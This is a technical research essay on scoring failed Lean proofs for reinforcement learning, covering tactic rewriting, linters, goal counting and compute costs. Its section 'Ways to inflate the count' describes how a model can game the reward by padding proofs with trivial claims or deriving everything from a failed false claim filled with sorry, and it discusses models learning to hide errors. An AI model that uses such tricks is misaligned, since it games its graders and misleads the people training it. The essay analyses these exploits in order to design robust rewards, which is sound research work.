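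### Rewriting the script

A rewriting program would replace each `first` with the alternative that worked, delete steps that did nothing, and expand `any_goals`, `all_goals` and `<;>` into one step per goal. Tools built for other purposes already do parts of this job.

Lean's `try?` tactic searches for a proof and suggests what it finds. According to Lean's documentation, its evaluator runs tactics built from combinators such as `first`, `try` and `<;>`, and returns suggested replacements. Another function can rerun a tactic from a saved state to check it before suggesting it. This is close to what a tool that rewrites `first` would need. However, Kim Morrison said in December 2025 that `try?` mostly tries to close goals, and doesn't suggest tactics that make progress without closing the goal. A variant, `try? +missing`, attempts partial proofs with `sorry` in the gaps.

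A related feature runs `try?` automatically where a proof is empty, contains `sorry` or ends with goals open. According to Lean's documentation, it skips any tactic that ran on more than one proof state, such as the right side of `<;>`, because a single suggestion can't be replayed on several goals. It also makes no suggestions if Lean logged any error other than unsolved goals, to avoid distracting someone in the middle of a repair. On the three-part theorem about a and b, it could therefore help with the version that uses `any_goals omega` but not with the bulleted one, although a scorer has to treat the two alike.

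Expanding a tactic into one step per goal is harder, because the goals it affects may not be known until it runs. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe a prover that learns from proofs converted into trees, with one tactic on each branch. They name `try`, `any_goals` and `<;>` among the features that complicate the conversion. They check each converted proof by running it, and 9.53% of the tactic proofs in Mathlib did not pass. Those were finished proofs that Lean accepts, and failed scripts written by a model could well be harder to convert.

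Goals can also depend on one another. To prove a ≤ c, a script can apply transitivity, which leaves the goals a ≤ m and m ≤ c with m unspecified. Closing one of them may fix m and so change the other. Steps that worked in the original order can then fail when a scorer runs them separately.

*The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for Coq. It describes rules for breaking compound tactics into simpler ones, but calls fully preserving the meaning "next to impossible" for some tactics. The system therefore runs both the original tactic and its expansion and compares the resulting proof states. This catches most changes in meaning, but a few tactics can still behave differently on two states that the comparison treats as equal.

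Deleting useless steps looks easier. Two linters cover most cases:

- *The unused tactic linter* in Mathlib checks that every tactic call changes something. It would flag a `try omega` that failed.
- The unreachable tactic linter, which Lean's own documentation now includes, warns about tactics that never run, such as `done` in `trivial <;> done`. It would flag the nine idle `assumption` steps in STP-Lean's Olympiad proof.

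This kind of cleaning works well on accepted proofs. Gu and colleagues ran the unused tactic linter on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 before shortening them with their model. The linter alone removed an average of 9.2% of each miniF2F proof and 7.4% of each PutnamBench proof. *AXLE* includes a tool that deletes unused tactics, unreachable tactics and unused intermediate claims, repeats until nothing changes, and undoes any deletion that causes an error. Kripner and Straka's prover removes a step, checks whether the rest still works, and starts again after each successful removal. In one typical run, this simplified 59% of proofs longer than one tactic.

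How much rewriting improves proofs depends on how clean they already are. *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026) describes an agent with automatic cleaning passes that delete redundant lines and replace slow tactics. In one development run on 15 problems, only 20 of the 135 calls that the agent's model made to these passes changed the proof.

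An error-graded reward has to compare failed proofs, and the linters are unreliable on those. According to *Disable `linter.unusedTactic` in errored proofs* (Yang, 2025), the false warnings after an error were new in Lean 4.19. Eric Wieser recalled that the linter used to stop early if a proof contained a `sorry`, including any that Lean inserts after an error. *Linters on v4.19.0-rc2* (Merten, 2025) gives a four-line theorem that produced no linter warnings in 4.18 but a warning on each line of the proof in the new version. A score based on these warnings would have changed with the upgrade even if the model had written the same proofs. Yang later linked to a change meant to fix the problem, but a linter that ignores failed proofs can't normalize them either.

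Some steps that do nothing are also deliberate. Arnez (2025), in *unused tactic linter for `show`*, asked for an exception for `show`, which people use to state what the goal should be at that point. Mathlib keeps a list of tactics that may leave the state unchanged, and its documentation describes a command, `#allow_unused_tactic!`, for adding to it. A model that can write commands before the theorem could add its own tactics to the list, so a scorer would have to ignore such commands.

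For the three-part theorem, a good rewriter would turn the bulleted version and the one with `any_goals` into the same script:

```lean
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · omega
  · sorry
  · sorry
```

For hiding errors to earn nothing, the rewrite has to replace both the failures Lean reported and those a combinator caught with `sorry`. If it only deleted no-ops, the `any_goals` version would lose its two failed attempts while the bulleted version kept two errors, so the scoring would still be unfair. Once every failure is a `sorry`, a scorer can count them.

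### Counting the goals that close

*ProofAug* (2025) already has an algorithm in Isabelle that looks for the largest working part of a proof written by a language model. The algorithm runs the proof one step at a time. When a step that should prove a statement fails, it replaces that step with `sorry`. When another kind of step fails, it replaces the innermost block around that step with `sorry`. ProofAug then tries to fill the gaps, but a reward could use the same algorithm to measure progress.

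In Lean, it might work like this:

1. Run the script until a step fails.
2. Restore the state from before that step, close the current goal with `sorry`, and continue with the next step. If the failure is inside a bullet or an intermediate claim, replace the rest of that block.
3. At the end, close every goal that is still open with `sorry`.
4. Recompile the new script, check that it has no errors, and divide the number of goals proved without `sorry` by the total.

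Lean's function for admitting a goal inserts a synthetic `sorry` by default, according to Lean's documentation. Synthetic placeholders can suppress the messages the scorer relies on, so the scorer should write an ordinary `sorry` into the script instead.

*Error Propagation with tryCatch* (Lima, 2025) describes another problem, in which a loop meant to fill every open goal with `sorry` always left the last one open. The loop probably ran once more after filling the last goal, found no goals and threw an exception, which made the surrounding catch restore the state from just before that goal was filled. A scorer with this bug would report an open goal that it had already filled.

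The length of Lean's goal list is also an unsafe count of what remains to be proved. A faulty tactic can remove a goal from the list without proving it, which leads to a kernel error. Mathlib's *The recover tactic modifier* describes a debugging tool, unrelated to the recovery flag, that puts such goals back. A scorer should check that each goal has a proof rather than that it has left the list.

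The table gives new scores for the versions of the three-part theorem. The second column counts every failure of `omega`, including caught ones. The last column shows what happens if a ≤ b, the only part `omega` can prove, comes second in the theorem instead of first.

| Tactics after `refine` | `omega` failures | Goals closed | Goals closed if a ≤ b comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| `· omega`, three times | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
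| `omega`, three times, run as written | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| `omega`, three times, filling each failed goal | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| `try omega`, three times | 2 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| `any_goals omega` | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| `all_goals omega` | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| `all_goals try omega` | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| `· try omega`, three times | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

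Every version that attempts each goal scores one out of three, in either order. In a group of only these versions, the rewards would all be equal, so GRPO would reinforce none of the styles. The script that stops after `refine` now ranks last, but it would rank first if the scorer recorded only tactic failures.

The flat script shows why the scorer has to continue after an error. If `a ≤ b` is the second goal, the first `omega` fails and Lean never runs the second, which would have proved it. If the scorer fills the first goal with `sorry`, the second `omega` can run and prove `a ≤ b`.

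In the version with three uses of `try`, no step fails visibly, so the scorer has nothing to replace and all three attempts run on the first goal. Removing every `try` beforehand would fix this example but break others. In a script that runs `try simp` and then `omega` on one goal, `simp` may fail harmlessly before `omega` finishes the proof. Without the `try`, the scorer would fill the goal after `simp` failed and run `omega` on the next goal.

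In a flat script, tactics can stop lining up with their goals in the same way whenever a goal needs several tactics. The scorer could instead run the remaining tactics on each open goal separately, starting from each line in turn. That takes more compute and gives the model credit for a search that the pipeline did. Bullets avoid the ambiguity because they show which tactics belong to which goal, so this kind of reward might encourage a model to use them.

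### Ways to inflate the count

A model can raise its share of closed goals by adding easy ones:

```lean
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ a := by omega
  have h₂ : 0 ≤ b := by omega
```

Natural numbers are never negative, so both claims are true but useless here. Ten such lines would raise the score from 1 of 3 (33%) to 11 of 13 (85%).

Models write trivial claims even without this incentive. Gu and colleagues had a model outline proofs as intermediate claims, then turned the claims into 518,000 separate theorems. A fixed list of automatic tactics proved 41% of them. One theorem only restated an assumption. A scorer could use a similar list to exclude trivial goals, but the list included `omega`, which proves a ≤ b, so the scorer would also exclude the only part of the example theorem that the model proved.

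The more direct solution is to fix the denominator in advance. In Dafny, Ma and colleagues could count the required obligations before training, but a Lean theorem starts as a single goal, and the proof determines how it splits. If the denominator is always one, the score is a success-only reward. For a theorem that joins three statements with "and", the pipeline could check each statement separately and always divide by three. Many theorems don't split this way, and using the number of steps in a reference proof as the denominator would penalize a model that found a different proof.

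A fixed denominator doesn't stop this script:

```lean
  have h₀ : False := by omega
  exact h₀.elim
```

The first line is a false claim, and `omega` fails to prove it. The scorer fills the gap with `sorry` and continues. Anything follows from a false statement, so the second line proves the whole theorem, and all three parts count as closed. To prevent this, the scorer has to reject any goal whose proof depends on a `sorry` elsewhere. But then, if a model states a true and useful lemma and fails to prove it, any correct work that builds on the lemma also earns nothing.

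Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, designed a reward that resists both padding and false claims. Their model proves that programs meet their specifications, and first splits the theorem G into lemmas L₁ to L_k. The split earns a reward only if Lean can prove G from the lemmas, the proof uses every one of them, and a random search finds no counterexample to any. The size of the reward depends on how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem:

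$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{T\log\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}}{d(G)},\ 0\right)$$

Here d counts the logical and program operators in a statement, and T controls how the formula combines the lemmas. The most complicated lemma dominates the sum. In Li and colleagues' example, the theorem has 18 operators and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. If T is 1, the reward is about 0.54. Adding a trivial third lemma makes the sum slightly larger and the reward slightly smaller, so padding never increases the reward.

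This reward measures how well the model divided the problem into lemmas, before it has proved any of them. For the proofs themselves, Li and colleagues trained the model to imitate successful proofs instead of using graded rewards. The operator count is also a crude measure of difficulty, since many famous hard theorems have short statements. The 8-billion-parameter model proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, but Li and colleagues say that reinforcement learning contributed modestly and that most of the ability came from the supervised training before it.

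A goal can also be true and hard to prove but irrelevant. Proving it could still register as progress in a goal count, much as Kim and Yun's reward gave the milder penalty to substitutions that led nowhere. The coding instructions in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) include a linter, `unusedHavesSuffices`, that flags intermediate claims a proof never uses. This works for finished proofs, but in an unfinished proof the step that would have used a claim may be missing, so the linter can flag useful claims along with irrelevant ones. A model can also make a claim look used by passing it to a tactic such as `nlinarith`, which accepts a list of facts and may not need them all.

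Scoring proofs by goal count removes the advantage of `try` and `any_goals`, but it rewards new kinds of padding unless the pipeline controls the list of goals. It also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because it ranks failed proofs against each other.

### The cost of checking twice

Recording caught exceptions should add little time, since Lean has already run the tactics that failed. Rewriting requires at least one more run to confirm that the new script behaves like the old one. Deleting steps one at a time is much slower. If a program starts over after every deletion, a 20-step script could need around 200 trials in the worst case. Kripner and Straka reduce the work by re-running only the part of the proof that a deletion affects.

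Counting goals requires recompiling the proof at least once. On eight processor cores, *AXLE* checked 5,000 proofs in 2,389 seconds, or about 3.8 core-seconds per proof. The median was about one second, but a tenth of the proofs took six seconds or more, so a budget based on the median would be far too low.

Recompiling each of the 40,000 attempts in Kim and Yun's training once would take about 42 core-hours at 3.8 core-seconds per attempt, or 40 minutes on 64 cores, compared with 22 hours for the training run itself. Even if every recompilation reached their 15-second limit, the total would be about 2.6 hours on 64 cores. These figures are rough because 94% of the proofs in the *AXLE* test were correct, and failed proofs may take longer. A scorer that recompiled each script five times would take five times as long.

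The pipeline could save much of this by re-measuring only groups in which every attempt failed, because the other groups already contain a success to learn from.

### The missing comparison

No published training run appears to compare raw error scores with normalized ones. Kripner and Straka's prover comes close. It removes redundant steps from proofs before learning from them, and it solved 50.8% of miniF2F within 16 attempts. But Kripner and Straka lacked the computing power to train a version without this cleaning, and they cleaned only successful proofs. Ji and colleagues tested a reward based on goals, also only on successful proofs.

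Gu and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned one model on original proofs and another on simplified proofs of the same problems, which cut the average length from 147 tokens to 85. The model trained on simplified proofs did slightly better. However, both models learned by imitation, so the experiment didn't involve a reward. The simplifier also replaced some arguments with shorter ones, so the gain may not come from removing useless steps.

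A first test would need no training. Researchers could take groups of failed proofs from an existing prover, score each proof once by its errors and once by its goals, and count how often the two scores rank different proofs first. If this is rare, normalizing would make little difference at the start of training. It could still matter later, because the raw score would reward any drift towards hiding errors.

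The full experiment would train copies of one model with four rewards: success only, raw tactic scores, tactic scores after rewriting, and goals closed out of a fixed total. All four should get the same computing budget, so the success-only version would use the time it saves on checking to make extra attempts. In Kim and Yun's setup, five runs with each reward would take about 1,760 GPU hours. If results varied between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two rewards' averages would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. A gain of 1.3 points, the size Kim and Yun reported on miniF2F, would then be barely detectable, so a larger set of test problems would help.

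Researchers should record caught exceptions and closed goals in every run, even when the reward ignores them. If training on raw scores makes caught exceptions more common in failed proofs without closing more goals, the model is learning to hide errors. If normalized scores prevent this and the model also proves more theorems, the extra checking is worthwhile. If neither kind of graded score beats success-only training on the same budget, there is little reason to grade failed proofs.
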